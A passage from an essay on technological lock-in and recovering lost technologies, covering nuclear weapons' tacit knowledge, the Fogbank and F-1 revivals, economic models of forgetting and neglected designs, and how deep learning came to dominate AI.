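Collins studied only a few laboratories, and the technique was very new. Once physicists understood why the lead had to be short, they could write that requirement down. So tacit knowledge can become explicit, but usually only while people are still using it.

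### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, although people often cite them as something that nobody can uninvent. If design work stopped for perhaps two generations and nobody new learned the skills, a state could still make the weapons again, but it would have to reinvent much of the process.

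Their first evidence, given in full in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), is that the original physicists badly underestimated the work of building an atomic bomb. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, from 1942, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, largely because the practical engineering proved much harder than expected.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models were approximations, and that they relied on judgement learned by working beside experienced colleagues. They had a motive to say so, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. But neither colleagues who supported a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of judgement.

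The third kind of evidence is how long each country took.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American design from a spy, and the British team included people who had worked at Los Alamos. Both set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 they had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

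These durations are weak evidence on their own. Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material as well, which usually took far more money and labour than design. The Soviet Union had to do this in a country devastated by war, as the two sociologists acknowledge in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a cleaner comparison because it could use the existing American stock of material and read Los Alamos's documents. It opened in 1952, its first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something new. The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which is evidence against the view that only personal contact can pass on the skill.

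MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a second attempt would have several advantages. The most important is knowing that the task is possible. The Soviet Union went from modest research to an all-out programme in 1945, after the Americans had shown that a bomb would work, and Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade France that it could build one too. Later teams also knew which approaches had succeeded, so they could pursue fewer at once. They could recruit people from civilian nuclear power and buy computers and other equipment that the first teams had to build themselves or do without.

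Iraq's experience suggests that buying equipment helps less than one might expect. Its nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s and acquired a great deal from Western companies, but it had no weapon by 1991. Major reasons included a shortage of skilled staff and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

"Uninvented" is therefore too strong a word for what would happen if practice stopped. A determined state would be delayed by years, which might give other countries time to notice and respond. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside unravelling the materials, institutions and beliefs that sustain the weapons.

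### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and then dismantled the factory, apart from a pilot plant for small test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. By then the agency had few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

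The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new factory early enough for two years of trial runs, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute. But the factory, due in March 2005, opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other weapons, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. Although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again", the agency shelved the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

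In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traces the problem to a missing impurity that the warhead needed. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their version produced a purer material than the original. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had no reason to record it as a requirement. The NNSA had to change the new process to make its product equally impure. The need for a short lead in the TEA laser had also gone unnoticed, but the physicists Collins studied could visit a working laser, whereas the old Fogbank factory was long gone by 2007.

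GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million. Solving the production problems cost $22 million, and developing a substitute after all cost $23 million. The other $24 million paid to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The total was 1% to 3% of the W76 programme's estimated cost, which ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion in different years. The $69 million does not include the price of the new factory, which the NNSA would have needed even if every original worker had stayed.

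The NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. Its statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), attributes the trouble to retirements and to the normal difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch. This can be reconciled with the auditors' account, because the agency had a recipe that left out something essential.

Poor management was also partly to blame. GAO points out that the factory opened a year late and that the first warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. With the full two years of trial runs, staff might have found the problem before it caused delays.

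### The Moon rocket's engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The engines last flew in 1973. Copies of the Saturn V's blueprints survive on microfilm, despite a popular story that NASA lost them. In the late 1960s the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, also compiled dozens of volumes about how it made its engines, in case anyone wanted to restart production.

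The drawings still left a lot out. Workers had built the F-1 largely by hand, and welders and machinists often kept their small adjustments to individual engines in their heads or in private notes.

In 2012 a group of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center began taking apart a stored F-1 engine to learn how it worked. They scanned the parts to make computer models. In January 2013 they fired another old engine's gas generator, which drives the pumps that feed fuel and oxygen to the main chamber. The generator worked well after more than 40 years.

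The engineers also avoided the most laborious part of the original development, because they could start with a design that burned smoothly. Early F-1s had suffered from violent pressure waves in the burning fuel, and Rocketdyne had run about 2,000 full-scale tests to solve the problem.

Even so, nobody proposed an exact copy. Rocketdyne and another company, Dynetics, offered NASA a simplified version called the F-1B, in which modern manufacturing would replace thousands of small pieces with a few dozen larger ones. NASA did not buy it. The Space Launch System, which sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in 2022, uses engines and boosters derived from the Space Shuttle. The F-1 remains out of production, but the United States has much of the same capability without it.

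### Measuring how fast companies forget

Economists treat experience as a stock that grows with production and wears away with time. In a simple version,

E(t) = δE(t − 1) + q(t),

where E is experience, q is the year's output and δ is the share of the previous year's experience that survives. Unit cost is proportional to E^(−b). With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by 20%, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

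If a factory loses 10% of its experience each year and stands idle for ten years, it keeps 0.9^10, or about 35%, of that experience. Its unit cost is then 0.35^(−0.32), or about 1.4, times what it was before.

That is still much cheaper than starting from nothing. If the factory had the equivalent of 100 units of experience when it closed, its first unit had cost about 4.4 times as much as its last. The first unit after the ten-year break would cost about a third as much as the original first unit. But recovery is slow, because experience keeps fading after production resumes. At 20 units a year, the factory needs five years to regain its old level of experience.

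Measured rates of forgetting are much higher than 10% a year. The best-known estimate comes from Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple calculated that a yard would retain only about 3% of its experience after a year. Peter Thompson re-examined the ships in 2007 with better data and found a loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month, which adds up to between a third and a half over a year.

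Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011 is valuable because production of the airliner slumped and then recovered. Deliveries fell from 41 in 1974 to 8 in 1978. The labour needed for each aircraft rose during the slump. An ordinary learning curve cannot explain this rise, because the total number built was still growing. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience each year.

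The next table applies the same 20% learning rate to each estimate.

| Source of the rate | Experience lost per year | Rise in unit cost after one idle year | Time for 100 units of experience to shrink to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 3% | 44 years |
| L-1011, Benkard | 39% | 17% | 9 years |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 36–51% | 15–25% | 6.5–10.5 years |
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 97% | About 200% | 16 months |

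The last column probably exaggerates the loss over a long break, because it assumes constant rates measured in factories that were still running, with large workforces and heavy staff turnover. Skills on the shop floor may fade within months, but drawings, tools and a proven design last for decades. At those rates, Marshall's engineers would have had nothing to work with after 40 years.

The model also assumes that forgetting makes production gradually more expensive. When the NNSA followed its reconstructed process for making Fogbank, it got a material it could not use. A smooth cost curve is little help in estimating how long it takes to discover what is missing.

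### When the second attempt is cheaper

Reviving a technology is likely to cost less than inventing it if the original makers spent most of their effort finding out what would work. Their successors can skip the failed designs and use better general-purpose tools. The Fogbank substitute is a small example. In 2000, computer models were not good enough to show convincingly that the substitute would perform like the original, but by 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to start developing it.

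Reviving a technology can cost more when the old product has to be matched exactly. The Navy preferred Fogbank to a cheaper and simpler substitute because Fogbank had a record in nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. The NNSA therefore had to reproduce even the accidental features of the old material. Modern rules added to the work, and the agency told the new factory's builders late in the project to meet stricter safety requirements.

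Lost suppliers can have the same effect. Paul Shawcross, of NASA's Office of Inspector General, argued that the main difficulties in rebuilding a Saturn V would be finding companies to make 1960s components and the lack of launch pads, which NASA had converted for the Shuttle. He thought that by the time engineers had redesigned the rocket around these problems, they might as well have started from scratch. A rocket designed from scratch would still satisfy Bostrom's conjecture.

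Good records make either route easier. Workers at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for weapons until the end of the Cold War, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) reports that their records now help the laboratory make the same kind of part. But the right page can be hard to find. The laboratory estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue its eight decades of weapons documents, and it now uses AI to search more than two million of them.

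But people can only record what they notice. A physical sample also preserves features that its makers overlooked, and later engineers can measure them with instruments invented since. Old stock can sometimes replace production altogether. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, the NNSA spent $11 million on a failed substitute for a plastic it no longer made, then recovered enough of the original from retired bombs. This worked partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to be refurbished by about two-thirds and the military had dropped a performance requirement from the 1960s.

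Continued small-scale practice retains experienced staff and their working habits, and it exposes gaps in the written instructions while someone can still fill them. When the NNSA resumed work at the Fogbank pilot plant in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality. The agency would probably have learned more, and sooner, if it had kept the plant running throughout the 1990s.

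Practice has to include testing the result. The United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees remembered confidence in computer predictions growing during the pause, especially after some of the senior staff left. When testing resumed, the laboratories found they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

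## How many workable designs are never tried?

People did try the main designs discussed so far. Shops sold Dvorak typewriters, electric cars carried passengers, and the Oak Ridge molten-salt reactor ran for four years. Histories like these are a poor guide to how many designs nobody tried, because an idea that was never sketched leaves historians nothing to study.

Many workable designs are probably never tried. The technological completion conjecture is about capabilities, so these designs matter to it only if some of them were the only way to achieve something important. Determinists think this is unlikely because they believe technology follows a nearly fixed course. Their opponents think much of that course is contingent, meaning that small accidents could have changed it.

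### The determinist case

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will invent much the same things, by similar methods and in a similar order, whatever they decide. They point out that each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs.

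They first cite simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passing a current through it. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

Isolated societies have also converged on the same solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often "only one efficient method" of solving a problem that societies face. If so, most untried designs would have worked poorly.

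An obvious objection is that several countries have held back nuclear power. One reply is that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well and cost about as much, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. On this view, the real test is a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons.

This concession considerably weakens the argument, because rival designs for one purpose are usually close substitutes, and by the same reasoning an industry could abandon one of them indefinitely. The concession also fits badly with the claim about one efficient method, since coal, gas, falling water and uranium can all supply a city's electricity. The remaining argument is that people will obtain important capabilities, which is close to Bostrom's conjecture and implies very little about designs.

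A neglected design with an extra property, such as greater safety, is not a perfect substitute for the adopted one. But the determinist prediction is strongest for technologies that quickly give their adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage, and safety often benefits an owner's neighbours more than the owner.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they think one generation is too short a test. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls the physicist Richard Seed's announcement in the 1990s that "Cloning is inevitable", and a February 2001 magazine cover that predicted a human clone within 12 months. Those forecasts were wrong about the timing, but they have little bearing on lock-in because the main obstacles to cloning people are laws and moral objections.

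### Many combinations, unknown value

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a radically different result. Clancy thinks that rerunning the history of technology would greatly change the timing, order and details, but that the major paradigms would still tend to show up eventually.

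New technologies largely combine existing ones, and a hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion sets of ten. One argument is that inventors search these combinations haphazardly, and that a few of the ideas they find get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the later effort. This resembles Arthur's model of adoption, except that the early lead also affects which designs anyone develops.

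However, most combinations may be useless, and different routes can lead to the same regularity in nature. Unlike evolution, inventors can also survey the options before they build anything. The article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models in which people combine objects at random and keep whatever proves useful. Growth always takes off eventually in these models, although nobody can predict which combinations will come first.

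The disagreement therefore depends on what fraction of those 17 trillion sets would work, which nobody knows. If one in a billion worked, there would be 17,000 workable designs, and inventors would probably miss most of them. If one in 10 trillion worked, there would be one or two.

### What duplicate discoveries can show

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of this view, a discovery made once is one that others would have made if somebody had not got there first, as someone else would have done in Darwin's case. The light bulb is often used as an example of multiple invention. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

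A list of simultaneous inventions shows that others could have found each one too. But it includes only what people found, so it is no evidence about designs that nobody found. Simultaneous inventors have also usually read the same science and want the same prize, so they are likely to overlook the same alternatives.

A count that includes discoveries made only once is more useful. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects several.

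| Evidence | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966: 1.2% said a rival had already beaten them on their current project | About 2.5% of projects, if they were halfway through on average |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| American patents: 1,329 disputes over who invented first, among about 6.3 million patents | 0.02% |

If duplicates are this rare, a field must be leaving many possible projects undone. Ecologists use the same logic to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If every protein structure that biologists could solve is equally likely to attract a team, a duplicate rate of 2.9% implies an average of about 0.06 teams per structure. For every structure somebody solves, about 16 others would then go unsolved in the same period. The true ratio would be higher if some structures attract far more interest than others, and lower if teams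 avoid topics where they expect competition.

A problem that is unsolved now may be solved later. Clancy calculates that an idea with a 2–3% chance of discovery each year has a 54–67% chance of remaining undiscovered after 20 years. The conjecture has no deadline, so the calculation is worth extending beyond 20 years.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still unfound after 20 years | After 100 years | After 10,000 years |
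|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 0.02% | 99.6% | 98% | 14% |

These figures assume a constant rate, but Clancy notes that the real one could rise as knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on. If a rate of 2.5% halved every 20 years, nearly half of such ideas would never be found, however long research continued elsewhere. The conjecture could therefore fail if the rate keeps falling, but not merely because the rate is low. Bostrom's argument that general progress makes neglected technologies easier amounts to predicting that the rate will eventually rise.

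Important ideas are more likely to be found because more people look for them. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of human knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. The ideas most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. Many people may want a capability while the only design that could provide it looks unimportant.

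### Isolated societies and small replays

Convergence among isolated societies is better evidence than simultaneous patents, because those societies did not share textbooks. But they converged on irrigation and writing, which are capabilities more than designs. Barnett and colleagues themselves mention that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China. The Inca kept their empire's accounts on knotted cords.

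Their comparison with biology has the same limit. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina, which is impressive convergence. But in the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. The octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells, yet no vertebrate has evolved away from the poorer arrangement.

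Kelly grants that convincing proof of technological inevitability would require running history more than once. Clancy thinks small-scale versions of this experiment show noticeable path dependence. Wars have created some rough versions by cutting scientists off from each other.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and, as Clancy recounts, found that their topics grew further apart each year of the war. The topics stopped diverging when journals began to circulate again, but they did not fully converge.

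The Cold War split between American and Soviet mathematicians lasted longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, it is far from clear that American mathematics improved dramatically once the barriers came down. The two sides may have independently found most of what mattered, or the most important results may have crossed the border anyway.

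Laboratory experiments can repeat the same choice under controlled conditions, but on a much smaller scale. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, gave chains of participants one of two starting solutions to the same task, with newcomers gradually replacing earlier members. Chains told that the final payoff of a new solution would be hard to predict kept their inherited solution for several generations of participants. Those who expected a predictable payoff soon explored alternatives and abandoned it. The actual payoffs were the same in both conditions. Reactor buyers in the 1960s faced similar uncertainty, since nobody could predict what an unfamiliar design would cost.

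Programming contests provide a longer record of search. *Agent vs. Agent*, a post by the software company MathWorks, describes its contests, in which players submitted code for a hard optimisation problem and were scored on the quality of the answer and the speed of the calculation. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 14 years of these contests. Players could copy one another, and successful small changes to the leading entry outnumbered successful leaps to a new approach by 16 to 1. Leaps varied far more in performance than small changes did. Within each contest, entries improved and became more alike.

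The players narrowed their search even though they could copy freely and faced almost no barriers to entry. But MathWorks did not rerun any contest with new players, so the data cannot show whether a second group would have settled on the same approach.

The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts replayed the adoption of music by putting the same unknown songs into several parallel online markets, where visitors could see how often earlier visitors in their own market had downloaded each song. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* explains that they measured unpredictability by how much a song's share of downloads differed between markets. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* attributes part of the mismatch between quality and popularity to social influence of this kind. Every song already existed, so the experiment, like Arthur's model, is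 evidence about which designs win and not about invention.

### Why researchers neglect a design they know about

Kelly also distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In The Technium, he writes that some "mad tinkerer" will eventually build a prototype of almost anything that people can build, but that few inventions will be widely used. The claim about prototypes is plausible for jetpacks, one of his examples. But a tinkerer cannot build a power reactor, and the professionals who could build one need funding.

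*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) explains why paid researchers may neglect a second-best technology that society will later need, even if they look ahead and make no mistakes. The simplest version of the model has two periods and one scientist, who divides her time between a technology that sells now and an alternative that does not. With probability p, the alternative replaces the current technology in the second period. Before then, with probability v, someone else improves on whatever the scientist has invented and takes her sales.

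Suppose that p = 0.5, v = 0.8, and the later improvement raises quality by a further 50%, so g = 0.5. If one period's use of the scientist's invention is worth 1, success is worth the following amounts.

| | Success with the current technology | Success with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To the scientist | 1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) = 1.1 | p(1 − v) = 0.1 |
| To society | 1 + (1 − p)(1 + vg) = 1.7 | p(1 + vg) = 0.7 |

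The scientist can sell an improvement to the current technology at once, but by the time anyone wants an improvement to the alternative, a rival has probably overtaken it. Society still benefits because the rival built on her work, but she earns nothing from that. If her chance of success grows with the square root of the time she spends, she gives the alternative less than 1% of her time, although about 14% would be best for society.

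Acemoglu shows that as v approaches 1, the scientist's time on the alternative falls to zero. In his full model of an economy, nobody works on alternatives, which is inefficient if switches between technologies are likely enough. Patents do not solve the problem because they expire and because a sufficiently inventive successor owes no royalties.

Kortum (2012) begins *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* by asking why better electric cars did not exist yet. The history of their batteries fits the model well, since a better battery could earn money immediately in portable electronics but not in cars.

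Disagreement among researchers can partly correct the bias, because some will be more optimistic than the market about the alternative, better suited to working on it, or fond of it. Acemoglu therefore thinks that "nerdy" indifference to profit can be good for growth. However, the scientists in his model always know about the alternative, so the model covers neglected designs but not those that nobody has imagined.

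### Races for quick results

Competition can distort research even if inventors collect the full value of their work. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, show that firms race towards easy projects that are worth less. They also find an opposite pull towards difficult inventions, where a firm can keep more of the value.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates the race with the example of a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, but whichever is invented second is worth only half as much. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first gives 6 + 5 = 11. The drug is also twice as quick to find. A patient firm with no rivals would still start with the vaccine, because it will make both discoveries and that order gives the higher total. A firm with a hundred rivals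 has little chance of making the second discovery, so it compares only the payoffs for the first. A month's work is twice as likely to produce the drug as the vaccine, and twice the chance of winning 6 is worth more than a single chance of winning 10, so the firm works on the drug.

More money makes this worse because higher payoffs attract more firms. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) similarly conclude that competitive markets put too many resources into areas with high returns.

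Bryan and colleagues estimated from drug companies' projects in the first half of 2020 that a planner acting for society would have had 74% more firms working on Covid-19 vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Racing caused only a small part of the vaccine shortfall, which arose mostly because a vaccine maker captures so little of a vaccine's value to everybody else. Large government subsidies helped firms take this neglected route anyway, and the public began to receive vaccines before the end of that year.

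Bryan and Lemus show that correcting the direction of research in general requires a policy that accounts for inventions people could have made but did not. Ordinary patents and prizes reward an invention regardless of what its makers passed over. Governments knew that they wanted a vaccine, but a funder who tried to account for passed-over inventions would have to judge the value of designs that do not exist.

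## How did deep learning come to dominate AI?

Deep learning became the dominant approach to AI after 2012, when neural networks began to win the field's accuracy contests by wide margins. Researchers had known most of the underlying methods for decades. But by 2012 they ranked methods mainly by accuracy, which they could now raise by using graphics chips and large datasets to build bigger networks.

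Deep learning won mostly on merit, if merit means accuracy. Lock-in better explains why researchers have since put so little effort into other approaches.

### From rules to scores

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) is a history of AI based on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 research papers. According to Koch and Peterson, AI researchers had no agreed way to settle disputes for three decades after the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Most leading figures worked on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate facts and rules written by people. They disagreed about whether to imitate human thought, rely on formal logic or combine many specialised modules. DARPA, the American military research agency, gave a few groups large grants with little oversight. These groups demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles, but the methods that worked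 usually failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities grew exponentially.

The main commercial product of this period was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules collected from specialists. Expert systems did well at narrow jobs such as reading mass spectrometry results. But engineers had to enter every relationship by hand. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the link between sex and such diseases. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s.

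In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed, the most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, and a year later it won decisively. Researchers call a test like this, with a fixed task, a shared dataset and a numerical score, a benchmark. Benchmarks soon spread to other parts of AI, including computer vision.

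### What the score left out

Several kinds of machine learning competed through the 1990s and 2000s. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of readable questions, while support vector machines have attractive mathematical guarantees. Computers and datasets were still small, so the main methods were about equally accurate, and researchers could choose between them on other grounds. One theory of learning took account of how much data and computing a method needed, and another favoured simpler models. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples.

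Benchmark tables gradually replaced learning curves. Suppose a readable model reaches 90% accuracy after 1,000 examples, and an opaque one reaches 91% after a million. A learning curve would make the first model's efficiency obvious, but a table of final scores ranks the second model higher. Leading conferences came to expect a record score from most papers, so the safest project for a researcher was to modify the current record holder slightly.

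Researchers also had a good reason to stop valuing simplicity, which turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy. Classical statistics suggested that a model with too many adjustable numbers would fit its training data well and new data badly, but enormous networks often predict better than smaller ones. Researchers had no such reason to stop valuing explanation, which was neglected because it didn't count toward a model's score. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, yet Koch and Peterson say that it brought biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

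Opaque models also made the field more dependent on benchmarks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later article on the same history, argues that deep learning's opacity made peer review and similar forms of judgement more difficult, which left benchmark scores as the main evidence. Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, defended using methods that lack a good theory. He compared researchers who insist on having one to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because it is brighter there.

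### How far the other approaches declined

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. Its error rate was more than 10 percentage points below any competitor's. AlexNet closely resembled LeNet, a network LeCun designed in 1989. But it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips.

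Koch and Peterson searched papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. They found that output on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while output on the others stayed roughly level. They describe the other approaches as having "effectively faded away", because their steady output was a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. For example, an approach that produces 500 papers a year has a 10% share of a field that produces 5,000, but a 2.5% share if the field grows to 20,000.

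A falling share suggests lower prestige and probably fewer new recruits, but the absolute amount of work matters more for the technological completion conjecture. Five hundred papers a year add to what people know, and millions of data scientists still use the older methods where a deep network would be impractical. The counts therefore suggest that deep learning displaced these methods from the centre of research without causing people to abandon them.

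Funding also moved toward deep learning. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing was "the path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. Interviewees at Google and Microsoft also thought that large companies had narrowed the field. These are industry insiders' opinions, but the reasoning matches Cowan's model, in which a planner sensibly stays with a design whose results are known.

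### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is the analytical engine, a general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Nobody built it, partly because Babbage had trouble getting parts made precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

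Hooker's most important example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight to reduce a network's errors, dates from 1963, and other researchers reinvented it twice. By 1989 LeCun had combined it with the type of network that AlexNet later used. But ordinary processors carried out instructions largely one at a time and fetched data through a narrow channel. Many of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s suited LISP and Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips made for video games could train neural networks. She contrasts a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

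Graphics chips suit neural networks because both depend on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids takes about two billion additions and multiplications, but the chip needs to move only about three million numbers to and from its memory. That is nearly 700 operations for every number moved. This saves energy because fetching a number from memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it. Most of the operations are also independent of each other, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at once.

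Other designs leave those units idle while earlier steps finish. In a decision tree, the next test depends on the result of the previous one, and the recurrent networks that once dominated language processing read a text one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies most large language models, avoids this delay during training. Dieleman (2026) explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that it can learn from every position in a text in parallel.

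Researchers designed capsule networks to fix a weakness of standard image networks, which cope badly with rotated objects. The new operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. This made capsule networks expensive to test at scale, though nobody knows whether they would have outperformed standard networks on hardware that suited both.

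### Chips, code, people and money

Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks, but chipmakers now design chips specifically for them. Hooker reports that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so companies build for tasks they expect to last.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that graphics chips bring in about 80% of revenue from AI chips, and that NVIDIA alone is forecast to hold 70–75% of the market for the rest of the decade. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025. Some start-ups, including Etched and d-Matrix, are designing chips specifically for transformers.

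Software strengthens the advantage of standard neural networks. Programmers use NVIDIA's graphics chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform, and engineers have spent years tuning code for the operations these networks need. An unusual operation runs slowly until someone writes equally well-tuned code for it.

Experienced staff matter too. Koch and Peterson describe training large networks as a craft that requires tacit knowledge and sometimes thousands of failed attempts, and they see universities as a training pipeline for the industry. A company that uses the standard design can hire people who already know it, and its profits pay for more chips. Data is less tied to one design, since the same text could train many kinds of model, but it gives learning methods an advantage over rules written by hand.

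In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) writes that this concentration speeds up work on methods that suit existing machines but may also narrow the range of methods too early.

Still, a new kind of language model is much cheaper to try than a new kind of reactor. Koch and Peterson estimate that training Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, cost $1 million to $2 million. Few university groups can afford that, but many companies can. Comparing a rival design with today's largest models would cost far more.

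### The case that deep learning deserved to win

Rich Sutton, who helped found the study of learning by trial and reward, offers a simpler explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that methods that can use ever more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in the board game Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then did better still. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

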